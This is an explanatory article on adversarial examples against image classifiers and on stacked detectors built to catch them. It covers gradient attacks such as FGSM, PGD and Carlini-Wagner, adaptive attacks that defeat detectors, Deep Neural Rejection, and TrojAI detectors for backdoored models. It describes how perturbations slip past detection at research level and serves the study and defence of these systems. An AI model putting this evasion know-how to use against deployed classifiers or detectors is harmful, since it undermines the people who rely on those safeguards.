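# Stacking the confidence outputs of several detectors against adversarial examples, and whether a perturbation fools only some of them

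## Adversarial examples, confidence vectors and kinds of attacker

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks, which are chains of simple numerical operations. A training procedure adjusts the settings of these operations until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with an illustration in which a network labels one picture "panda" but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

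The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They also reported that images built to fool one network tended to fool other networks, even ones trained on different data. Researchers call this transfer.

Some defenders try to train a network that labels the changed picture correctly. Others accept that the network will make mistakes and add a system that detects and rejects suspicious inputs. One family of these systems uses stacking, which means running several classifiers on the same picture, joining their outputs into one list of numbers and passing the list to a further classifier. The assumption is that a change which fools one classifier may not fool the others. Experiments that test this assumption are easy to misread because their results depend heavily on what the attacker is allowed to change and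 know, and on what counts as a successful defence.

### How much the attacker may change

The perturbation is the difference between the changed picture and the original. To measure it, researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and then apply a norm, which reduces all the changes to a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

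The L-infinity and L2 sizes of the same perturbation can differ a lot, so a perturbation size can be interpreted only if the norm is known. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 pixels each. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 in both norms.

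The perturbation size ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Given a picture x whose true class is y, a changed picture x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier C if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and C(x′) ≠ y. This definition is for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong class counts. In a targeted attack, C(x′) must be the particular wrong class the attacker wants.

How large a perturbation can be and still count as slight depends on the images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's answer on a photograph with an L-infinity ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST they used 0.25. They could justify the larger value because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them easily after such a change, whereas a change of 0.25 would be obvious in a colour photograph.

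Goodfellow (2018) later argued in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* for a wider definition, which counts any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attack fails. On this view, limiting the perturbation to ε is mostly a convenience for researchers, because a small enough change leaves the image's original label valid and nobody has to pay a human to check it. He calls the resulting contest a toy game that is useful for basic research but does not model real security problems. If only successful attacks counted as adversarial examples, every classifier's error rate on them would be 100% by definition. Papers on detection differ on whether they count failed attacks, and this affects their scores.

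### From logits to a confidence vector

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logits. The softmax function turns these into a confidence vector, a set of scores between 0 and 1 that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

A made-up network with three classes gives a picture logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and bird. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the confidence vector (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), so the label is cat. The other rows below show what two kinds of attack might do to the same picture.

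| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, bird) | Confidence vector | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cat | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | cat |
| Pushed just over the boundary | 1.5, 1.9, 0.1 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.09 | dog |
| Pushed far over the boundary | 1.0, 5.0, −1.0 | 0.02, 0.98, 0.00 | dog |

A network can be very confident in a wrong answer, so one model's confidence is a poor way to detect an attack, even though the scores look like probabilities. Treating a low top score as a warning sign would work in the middle row, but in the bottom row the network is wrong and far more confident than it was about the real cat. Such errors are not rare. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one kind of network on MNIST with ε = 0.25, it got 89.4% of the pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This is a good part of the reason for looking at several confidence vectors side by side.

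### The attacks

The attacks relevant here rely on gradients. A network's loss is a number that grows as its output moves away from the right answer. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute how steeply the loss would rise or fall if a given pixel were brightened, and can do this for every pixel.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss). It needs very little computation but rarely finds the smallest change that would fool the model.

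Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of that kind, pulls the picture back within distance ε of the original after each one, and usually begins from a random point inside that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

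*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest perturbation instead of using a fixed budget. It treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the shortest L2 step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were about five times smaller than those of FGSM, or smaller still on large photographs.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small perturbation, but trades its size against a second term. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise

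‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(highest other logit − logit of the target class, −κ)

where c sets the balance between the terms. With κ = 0 the search gains nothing more once the target class is level with its nearest rival, so the result sits close to the boundary, much like the middle row of the table. With κ = 4 it keeps going until the target leads by 4, as dog does in the bottom row. The high-confidence variant is simply this attack with a large κ. It needs a larger perturbation, and in return it removes the hesitant scores that a detector might look for.

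A good result against DeepFool therefore applies to inputs that have barely crossed a decision boundary. It is weak evidence of performance against the high-confidence variant or against PGD with a large ε.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers sort attackers by their access to the main model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker cannot see the model's internals, and either sends it inputs and watches the outputs or attacks a model of their own, hoping that the same examples will also fool the main model. Grey-box access lies in between. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) defines it as knowing the training data but not the architecture, so the attacker trains a substitute model and attacks that. Usage varies, and Goodfellow complains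 that papers on "black box" attacks allow quite different amounts of access.

Attackers also differ in what they know about any detector used alongside the main model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner describe three kinds. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the main model and does not know that a detector is in place. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and designs the attack to get past both the model and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector itself. Plainer names for the first two are the unaware attacker and the adaptive attacker.

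So an attack can be white-box on the main model and still unaware of the detector. In *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) tested a stacked detector, SFAD (Selective and Feature based Adversarial Detection), against an attacker with full access to the main network and no knowledge of the detector. They assumed that an adaptive attacker would find the task very hard because the system combines several checks, and left that experiment for future work. A reader could easily mistake these white-box results for results against an attacker who also knows the detector.

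A detector can be far less accurate against an attacker who knows about it than against one who doesn't. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector designed by Gong and colleagues, a separate network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. It was 98% accurate on MNIST against an unaware attacker. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, with "adversarial" as an eleventh class after the ten digits, and attacked that. They succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. This was a single detector rather than a stack, so the result does not settle whether stacks fail in the same way.

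Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, give a reason for the gap. An attack that ignores the defence isn't designed to avoid the regions where the defence rejects inputs, so many of its examples land there. Goodfellow distinguishes the cases by who moves first. When the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, but when the defender does, the attacker adapts and the problem becomes extremely difficult. Testing a new detector only on old attacks covers only the case where the attacker moves first.

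### Rejection and how detection accuracy is counted

Rejection means that a system does not classify an input it flags as anomalous. The simplest rule rejects an input if the highest score in the final output is not above a threshold θ. With θ at 0.6 in the three-class example, the system accepts the original cat, which scores 0.67, and rejects the middle picture, which scores 0.54, but it accepts the bottom picture as a dog with a score of 0.98.

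Raising θ catches more attacks but also rejects more clean pictures. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the system wrongly flags or rejects. A detection rate is meaningless without it, since a detector that rejects everything catches every attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Carlini and Wagner found that two detectors could catch 70% of attacks only by flagging 40% of clean pictures. Sotgiu and colleagues set θ so that their system rejects 10% of clean inputs, and Aldahdooh and colleagues adopted the same rate for SFAD. That rate is reasonable for comparing methods but hard to accept in practice. If one picture in a thousand is an attack, the system would reject about a hundred clean pictures for every attack it receives.

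Sotgiu and colleagues count a rejection as an error on clean inputs but as correct on perturbed ones, where the original label also counts as correct. This is reasonable, because refusing a manipulated input is a safe outcome, but it means that measured accuracy can rise when an attack begins. For example, a system that rejects 10% of clean pictures, labels 88% correctly and mislabels 2% has a clean accuracy of 88%. Under a perturbation too faint to change any of its decisions, its accuracy would be 98%.

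The published SFAD results include a real case of this. Under FGSM with ε = 0.05 on MNIST, the main network alone still labelled 96.31% of the attacked digits correctly, so the attack mostly failed even without a detector. With the detector, Aldahdooh and colleagues report a total accuracy of 99.96%, which combines the 76.99% of inputs that passed and were labelled correctly with the 22.97% that were rejected. The main network had labelled most of the rejected digits correctly (96.31 − 76.99, or about 19 of the 23 percentage points), but the total accuracy counts them as successes for the defence.

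In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues define the detection rate more strictly, counting only attacks that fooled the main network. For the high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, SFAD's total accuracy is 56.02%, but it falls to 40.32% on successful attacks alone.

### Two things called a detector

Gong's network classifies images as clean or adversarial and does not identify what they show. It needs adversarial images to train on, so its designers have to choose in advance which attacks to prepare for.

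The parts inside SFAD and the Deep Neural Rejection system of Sotgiu and colleagues are classifiers over the ordinary classes, although the SFAD paper calls them adversarial example classifiers. Each learns only from clean pictures and returns a confidence vector over the same ten digits or objects as the main network. An unusual pattern in those scores, such as low confidence or disagreement with the main network, is the sign of an attack. "Base classifier" is a clearer name for these parts, with "detector" kept for the whole system that flags or refuses an input.

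Three binary detectors pass three numbers to the next stage, whereas three ten-class base classifiers pass thirty, including each classifier's confidence in every wrong class. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a mixed design by Monteiro and colleagues that feeds the outputs of two ordinary classifiers into a binary detector, on the hypothesis that different models make different mistakes on the same attack.

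## Stacking: a classifier trained on the outputs of other classifiers

Stacking is a general method of combining classifiers, about twenty years older than research on adversarial examples. Wolpert (1992) introduced it in *Stacked Generalization* to improve accuracy on ordinary data. At the time, someone with several models for one task would usually average their predictions or keep the model that did best on data it had not trained on. Wolpert proposed training a second model to turn all their predictions into an answer.

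In one experiment, he predicted how an English speaker would pronounce the middle letter of a seven-letter stretch of text. He built three simple models that used only the third, fourth and fifth letters, respectively. They were right 23%, 69% and 25% of the time. A second-stage model that received only their three guesses was right 88% of the time. This was a favourable case because each model had a piece of the input that the other two lacked, whereas the image classifiers in a stack often all receive the same picture.

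### Training a stack

A defender with 1,000 labelled pictures, ten classes and three base classifiers could train a stack as follows:

1. Split the pictures into five groups of 200, called folds.
2. Train each base classifier on four of the folds and record its confidence vectors for the 200 pictures in the fifth.
3. Do this five times, leaving out a different fold each time. Every picture now has three confidence vectors, all from classifiers that did not train on it.
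4. Join the three vectors for each picture into one row of thirty numbers, and attach the picture's true label.
5. Train the second-stage classifier on the 1,000 rows.
6. Train each base classifier again, this time on all 1,000 pictures.

A new picture then goes through the three final base classifiers, and the second stage predicts its class from their thirty scores. With N base classifiers and C classes, the second stage receives N × C features. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) describes a stack that classifies database requests as harmless or malicious. It has three base classifiers and two classes, so its second stage receives six numbers.

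The procedure above takes 19 training runs: 15 for the folds, 3 for the final base classifiers and 1 for the second stage. Wolpert's version left out a single example at a time, which would need 3,000 runs instead of the 15.

Wolpert called the choice of second stage and its inputs a "black art". In *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, Ting and Witten (1999) tested several options on ten datasets, using a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probability model) and a nearest-neighbour classifier as the base. Their best second stage was a linear regression on the confidence scores, which had a lower error rate than the best single base classifier on nine datasets and the same rate on the tenth. When the regression received only the predicted labels, its error rate was lower than the best base classifier's on five datasets and higher on two. A decision tree trained on the confidence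 scores as the second stage did worse than the best base classifier on seven of the ten. So confidence scores carry useful information that labels lack, but a badly chosen second stage can make the system less accurate than one of its base classifiers.

Newer stacks often use a more flexible second stage. *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network for this stage that also scores how much each base model contributed to the decision.

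### Why the predictions must be held out

Steps 2 and 3 take the most computation, but they are needed because a classifier's outputs on its own training data are a poor guide to its outputs on other data. Skipping them would mean training the base classifiers once and recording their outputs on the same pictures.

A nearest-neighbour classifier shows this most clearly. It labels a picture by finding the most similar pictures in its training set. A training picture's closest match is itself, so the classifier looks almost perfect on that set, and a second stage trained on those outputs would learn to rely on them alone. On Waveform, one of Ting and Witten's datasets, the nearest-neighbour classifier got 26.2% of new examples wrong, against 17.1% for naive Bayes. Because Ting and Witten used held-out predictions, their regression gave naive Bayes the largest weight for all three classes.

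Neural networks have the same problem. Many fit their training images almost perfectly, so without held-out predictions, all three base classifiers would be confident and correct in nearly every row. The second stage would see almost no examples of a base classifier making a mistake, so it could not learn which one to follow when they disagree.

scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.StackingClassifier*, a standard software tool for building stacks, makes held-out predictions by default, with five folds. Users can supply base classifiers that they have already trained, but the developers warn of a "very high risk of overfitting" if these trained on the same data as the second stage. Overfitting means learning patterns that hold in the training data but not beyond it. *A Leakage-Free Stacked Ensemble Method for Multiclass Classification* (2026) still lists the reuse of training data as a frequent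 fault of stacks.

### Other ways to use several classifiers

Averaging takes the mean of the classifiers' confidence vectors and picks the class with the highest value. Voting counts only each classifier's top class. Neither method has parameters to learn. Wolpert pointed out that averaging, which weights every model equally, and keeping the best single model, which gives that model all the weight, are both special cases of stacking with a very crude second stage.

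Learned weights help most when the base classifiers differ widely in accuracy. In Ting and Witten's experiment, the three base classifiers had error rates of 2.6%, 22.7% and 51.0% on a dataset of spoken vowels. A majority vote had an error rate of 13.0% because the two poor classifiers could outvote the good one. Stacking gave the good one nearly all the weight and had an error rate of 2.5%. On datasets where the three were about equally accurate, voting did nearly as well as stacking.

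Modern image networks are closer to the second case. In *CORE-STACK+* (2026), the best of fourteen networks correctly labelled 83.1% of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Averaging all fourteen gave 83.9%, and a linear stack gave 84.2%. A gain of 0.3 percentage points over averaging is a weak reason to train a second stage, so a defender who uses one needs it to help with attacked pictures.

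A different kind of rule flags an input if any detector fires, without classifying what the input shows. It catches every attack that at least one detector catches, but it also raises all their false alarms. If three detectors each flag 5% of clean inputs and their mistakes are independent, the combined alarm flags 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of clean inputs. Some systems use both this rule and stacking. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a stack of seven classifiers checks network traffic first, and the traffic it labels harmless goes to a second detector. The second detector can catch attacks the stack missed but cannot undo the stack's false alarms.

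Knowledge distillation is easy to confuse with stacking because it also trains one model on another's confidence vectors. A stacked classifier takes those vectors as inputs, so every base classifier has to run on every new picture. Distillation instead uses them as targets when training a "student" network to produce the same scores as a "teacher". The student then runs alone, so the defender has no set of answers to compare.

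### One attacked picture and three classifiers

Suppose an attacker has perturbed a picture of class 1, and three base classifiers return these confidence vectors:

- A: (0.02, 0.97, 0.01)
- B: (0.60, 0.30, 0.10)
- C: (0.70, 0.20, 0.10)

The perturbation has fooled A, which is very confident in class 2, but B and C still favour class 1. The table shows the results of applying different rules to these outputs. The two stacks are the simplest kind, with one weight per base classifier.

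| Rule | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.07 | class 2 (wrong) |
| Vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | 0 votes | class 1 (right) |
| Stack with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.08 | class 1 (right) |
| Stack with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 | class 2 (wrong) |

An alarm that sounds whenever two classifiers disagree would flag the picture without naming a class.

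The average goes wrong because A is so confident. On clean pictures, letting confidence count is sensible. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared pairs of image networks on the pictures that only one of the two labelled correctly. When the networks had learned from very different data, the correct one tended to be more confident.

An attack can make a network more confident about attacked pictures than clean ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports how well a network's top score separates clean pictures from ones attacked with PGD. The measure is the chance that a random clean picture has a higher top score than a random attacked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.370 at an L-infinity ε of 2/255 and 0.023 at 8/255, so at the larger size the attacked picture almost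 always had the higher score. A rule that favours confident classifiers will then tend to favour the ones the attack has fooled.

For the stack, the answer depends on the weights. Class 1 wins only if

0.30 × (weight of B) + 0.50 × (weight of C) > 0.95 × (weight of A)

If B and C have equal weights, each weight must be about 19% larger than A's. Training on clean data could easily produce the opposite, because it gives more weight to the most accurate base classifier. In a defence, that may well be the main network, which is also the attacker's most likely target.

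A more flexible second stage, one not limited to fixed weights, could learn that very high confidence from A combined with uncertainty from B and C is suspicious, and output class 1 or abstain. But its training data would need to include that pattern or a similar one.

### When the attack fools all three

Now suppose that the perturbation works on every base classifier:

- A: (0.02, 0.97, 0.01)
- B: (0.10, 0.85, 0.05)
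- C: (0.08, 0.90, 0.02)

The average score for class 2 is 0.91, and the vote is unanimous. Any stack with positive weights also picks class 2. A more unusual second-stage classifier could in principle pick class 1 here, but it would be less accurate on clean pictures.

The second stage receives only these nine numbers. A clean picture of class 2 could produce the same nine, or nine too close for any practical rule to tell apart. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input, so it must be wrong about one of the two pictures. Refusing to answer doesn't solve this, because the system would also refuse the clean picture. The best rule chooses the class that is more common among inputs with those scores, which in normal use is class 2.

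A second stage could still learn to spot attacked pictures if they leave some trace in the scores, such as an unusual split between the two losing classes. This might work against an attacker who is unaware of the second stage, but an adaptive attacker can try to remove the trace by including it in the attack's objective.

Wolpert noticed that two training examples with different correct answers could produce identical inputs to the second stage. He thought this would be rare in practice, and it may be on ordinary data, but an attacker tries to make it happen. His remedy was to give the second stage the original input along with the predictions. If that input is an image, the second stage becomes another image classifier, and the attacker can perturb its input pixels directly.

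Unanimous mistakes also happen without an adversarial attack. In *From Description to Score* (2025), six language models rated software vulnerabilities on several scales. On the scale for how complex an attack on the vulnerability would be, all six were wrong in 17.9% of cases, so no vote among them could have been right in those cases. A stacked classifier could correct some of these errors if the models always err in the same direction, because it can learn a consistent bias, but it cannot if the same outputs are usually right.

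### What clean data can teach a second stage

A stack meant to detect attacks depends on what it has learned about disagreement between classifiers, and clean data contain very little of it. Two classifiers can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so if each is 99% accurate, they disagree on at most 2% of pictures. With three such classifiers, there is some disagreement on at most 3%.

The figure is usually below that limit. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of networks of the same design on the same pictures, varying only the random starting point or the order of the data. The two networks disagreed on new pictures roughly as often as a single network was wrong, which is about half the maximum. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) had already reported this for classifiers trained on separate data. Using different designs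 helps less than one might hope. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen image networks and found that their errors coincided more than different people's errors did.

Defenders can get more disagreement by choosing base classifiers that were trained differently. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 models and found that two models shared fewer errors the more their training methods differed, and the fewest when their training data differed too. Their main comparisons used networks that were 74% to 78% accurate, which left many errors to compare. On an easy task such as MNIST, even quite different classifiers will agree on almost everything.

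Clean pictures that all the base classifiers score identically can't determine the weights. If all three give a picture the scores (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 produce exactly the same output as weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Yet the two stacks in the table above use these weights, and they gave opposite answers once the attack had fooled A. The weights therefore depend on any preferences the designer has built into the training procedure and on the few clean pictures on which the classifiers differ. Those pictures are probably also a poor model of an attack. A badly written 4 that might be a 9 is likely to lower the confidence of several classifiers, whereas an attack can make one classifier assign 97% confidence to a wrong answer while barely affecting the others.

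Rare patterns are also unreliable to learn from. Wolpert worked through a simple case in which a base model is right 70% of the time, whatever it predicts, and can be wrong in only one way for each prediction. The second stage should always follow this model, but if it copies the majority of its training examples for a given prediction, it will override the model whenever most of those examples were errors. The chance of this is about 22% with three examples and about 3% with 21. Wolpert therefore recommended smooth second stages that pool many examples and don't reproduce each one exactly. This works well for clean data, but a smooth rule is also less able to single out the odd combinations of scores that an attack might produce.

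A second stage trained only on clean data has to extrapolate under attack, because it receives combinations of scores that were rare or absent in its training data. Its answer may still be right, but little in its training makes that likely. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) compared voting, averaging and stacking in network intrusion detection systems, using attacks made against other models. None of the three consistently improved robustness, which the paper attributes to weaknesses shared by the base models. Defenders can add attacked inputs to the second stage's training data, or use a combiner that rejects unfamiliar scores, as Deep Neural Rejection does.

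### The TrojAI stacks

Even without an attacker, a second stage can do much worse on new data than on its training data. The clearest figures come from TrojAI, a US government research programme, whose results Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) published in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. TrojAI studied trojans, a different threat from adversarial examples. A trojan is a hidden flaw that someone plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data, so that a trigger such as a small patch in a picture makes the model misbehave. Each TrojAI detector examined a trained model and returned the probability that it contained a trojan.

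The programme ran in competitive rounds. For the first nine, the evaluators trained two kinds of second-stage model, LASSO and support vector regression, on the confidence scores of the better detectors (5 to 20 per round). LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, so it tends to keep only some of the detectors. Support vector regression can fit more complicated relationships, and the evaluators first compressed its inputs into fewer numbers to limit overfitting.

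They scored everything by cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answered 50% would score 0.693. The detectors were not trained on the "test" models in the table below, but the second stages were, so only the held-out columns measure how the stacks perform on new data.

| Round and type of model | LASSO, test | LASSO, held out | Support vector, test | Support vector, held out | Best single detector, held out |
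|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.274 | 0.221 | 0.189 | 0.258 | 0.225 |
| 2, images | 0.267 | 0.716 | 0.266 | 0.414 | 0.383 |
| 3, images | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.191 | 0.232 | 0.293 |
| 4, images | 0.212 | 0.247 | 0.156 | 0.259 | 0.318 |
| 5, sentiment of reviews | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.087 | 0.179 | 0.241 |
| 6, sentiment of reviews | 0.166 | 0.343 | 0.240 | 0.337 | 0.296 |
| 7, names in text | 0.226 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.188 | 0.322 |
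| 8, question answering | 0.253 | 0.483 | 0.334 | 0.701 | 0.399 |
| 9, mixed language tasks | 0.330 | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.605 | 0.391 |

On the test models, one of the two stacks had the best score in every round, but on the held-out models a stack came first in only five of the nine. The worst failure was in round 2. The two stacks had almost identical test scores of 0.266 and 0.267, which correspond to giving the right answer a probability of about 77% each time, so the test scores could not have been used to predict which stack would do much worse on held-out models. There, the support vector stack's score rose to 0.414, while LASSO's rose to 0.716, which is worse than answering 50% for every model.

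Reese and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and most of the figures fit that explanation. Between test and held-out models, loss changed by an average of 14% for the best single detectors, 51% for LASSO and 60% for the support vector stacks. The support vector stacks, which are more flexible than LASSO, had the better test score in six of nine rounds, but LASSO had the better held-out score in six. Round 2 is an exception because LASSO did far worse, though missing held-out results for some detectors may have contributed.

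They also suspected that the detectors were too similar. They had justified the stacks partly by Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that a majority vote approaches certainty as more voters join, provided each is right more often than not and they err independently. The detectors' scores were far from independent, with average correlations between 0.68 and 0.87 depending on the round. But correlation cannot be the whole explanation, because round 7 had one of the highest averages and both stacks did very well in it. Accurate detectors will correlate to some extent because they track the same truth, but a stack's success depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

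A second experiment in the same report suggests that the failures were not inherent in stacking. For rounds 3 and 6, the evaluators used a random forest as the second stage, which averages the answers of many small decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. In round 6, where both earlier stacks had done worse than the best single detector, the forest scored 0.203 on held-out models, well ahead of that detector's 0.296 (lower is better). Combining detectors from several research teams also helped. In round 3, forests limited to a single team's detectors scored between 0.233 and 0.380, while a forest using all 17 detectors scored 0.148 and one using five detectors chosen from across the three teams scored 0.149.

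## Deep Neural Rejection: one classifier per layer and a combiner that can refuse

Deep Neural Rejection (DNR) is a stack whose second stage can reject an input instead of classifying it. Sotgiu and colleagues designed it as an addition to an existing image network. Each layer of that network turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers, called a representation. DNR's base classifiers take these representations as input instead of the image, with a separate classifier for each of three layers.

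Deep Neural Rejection grew out of Neural Rejection (NR), which Melis and colleagues proposed in 2017. NR has a single classifier, attached to the last layer before the output, and no combiner. By that layer, even a small perturbation can make an attacked picture look just like a clean picture of the wrong class. Sotgiu and colleagues added classifiers on earlier layers, hoping that something odd would still show there.

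DNR handles a picture in five steps:

1. The network processes the picture, and DNR copies the output of the three chosen layers.
2. The base classifier for each layer returns one score per class.
3. DNR joins the three lists, which gives thirty numbers for a ten-class task.
4. The second-stage classifier, or combiner, turns the thirty numbers into ten final scores.
5. If the highest final score is above the threshold θ, that class is the answer. Otherwise DNR rejects the picture.

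The decision does not use the network's own output. All four added classifiers are support vector machines (SVMs) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, and rejection depends on a property of that kernel.

### Why an RBF score falls with distance

An SVM stores some of its training examples, the support vectors, and compares each new input with them. With an RBF kernel, the score for a class is

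score(z) = α₁ exp(−γ‖z − z₁‖²) + … + αₙ exp(−γ‖z − zₙ‖²) + b

where z is the new representation and z₁ to zₙ are the stored ones. The weights α are positive for stored examples of the class and negative for the rest, b is a constant, and γ controls how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance. Each exponential equals 1 when z coincides with the stored example and approaches 0 as z moves away. Far from all the stored examples, only b is left.

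In a made-up example, the representation z is a single number. The SVM has stored one cat at 0 and one dog at 4, with weights of 1 and −1, γ = 0.25 and b = 0. The table compares this SVM with a linear classifier whose cat score is (2 − z)/2.

| Input | RBF cat score | RBF dog score | Linear cat score | RBF answer with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the stored cat) | 0.98 | −0.98 | 1 | cat |
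| 2 (halfway) | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 4 (the stored dog) | −0.98 | 0.98 | −1 | dog |
| −4 (far from both) | 0.02 | −0.02 | 3 | reject |

An ordinary network, which ends in a linear layer followed by softmax, would be 99.8% confident in "cat" at −4 (the last row), compared with 88% for the real cat. The RBF scores there are close to zero, so a simple threshold rejects the input. This property is called compact abating probability.

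These distances are between representations, not pictures, so an attacked photograph can still look like a cat to a person while its representation is at 4, where it gets the dog's full score. RBF rejection can therefore catch an attack that leaves the representation in empty space, but not one that moves it all the way to another class.

The combiner applies the same principle to the base classifiers' scores. In the earlier example, an attack fools classifier A while B and C still favour class 1. If all three normally give the right class a score of 0.98 on clean pictures, and γ = 1, the value Sotgiu and colleagues used for the combiner, then the attacked scores have a similarity of 0.11 to those of a typical class 1 picture and 0.15 to those of a typical class 2 picture. Both are low, so the combiner would probably reject. When the attack fools all three, the similarity to class 2 is 0.96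 and the combiner accepts the wrong answer. An RBF combiner can thus reject unfamiliar patterns of disagreement without training on attacks, which a combiner with fixed linear weights cannot do.

### Training and clean accuracy

Sotgiu and colleagues started from networks trained on 30,000 MNIST digits or 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each of five runs, they drew 10,000 other images to train the SVMs and 1,000 for testing. They used the usual stacking procedure with three folds. Training DNR required only clean images, whereas most earlier detectors that used several layers also required adversarial ones.

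Setting θ for the 10% rejection rate only requires scoring a set of clean pictures and placing θ where a tenth of their top scores fall below it. The SecML software tutorial *Deep Neural Rejection* does this with the test digits themselves, so the rate is exact for those digits but could differ for new ones.

The extra layers did not help on clean pictures, so any case for DNR over NR has to come from attacked pictures. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu's doctoral thesis (2023), gives accuracies of 96.1% for DNR and 98.4% for NR on MNIST, and 91.3% and 91.5% on CIFAR-10. These figures must leave rejection out, because a system that refuses 10% of clean pictures can't label more than 90% of them correctly.

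### An attack that takes rejection into account

To test DNR against an adaptive attacker, Sotgiu and colleagues wrote an objective for the whole system. The attacker looks for a picture x′ within distance ε of the original that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Ω(x′) = (score of the true class) − (highest score of any wrong class)

The scores come from the combiner, and the wrong classes don't include the rejection class. If they did, the attack could optimize toward a rejection, which is no use to the attacker. Excluding it makes the attack raise the score of a real class.

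The objective does not quite match the attacker's goal because it leaves out θ. Suppose θ is 0.5. Scores of −0.6 for the true class and 0.1 for the best wrong class give Ω = −0.7, but DNR rejects the picture because both scores are below θ. Scores of 0.4 and 0.8 give Ω = −0.4, and the attack succeeds. Minimising Ω can therefore favour a picture that DNR rejects over one that it accepts and misclassifies.

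Sotgiu and colleagues minimised Ω with a version of PGD that, at each iteration, tries a series of step sizes, each double the last, and keeps the best. They measured ε in the L2 norm and counted rejected attacks as correct. The table gives accuracies from the thesis for this line search and for standard PGD, which uses a fixed step size. ImageNet10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | NR | DNR |
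|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 1.5, line search | 20% | 60% | 71% |
| MNIST, ε = 1.5, standard PGD | 25% | 82% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2, line search | 42% | 46% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2, standard PGD | 38% | 43% | 95% |
| ImageNet10, ε = 1.0, line search | 23% | 41% | 55% |
| ImageNet10, ε = 1.0, standard PGD | 24% | 43% | 58% |

DNR did better than NR in every row, but it already failed on nearly half the CIFAR-10 pictures at an L2 change of 0.2. Spread evenly over a picture, that change is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an image file. On MNIST, an L2 change of 1.5 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 5% of the full range, which is still small for black-and-white digits.

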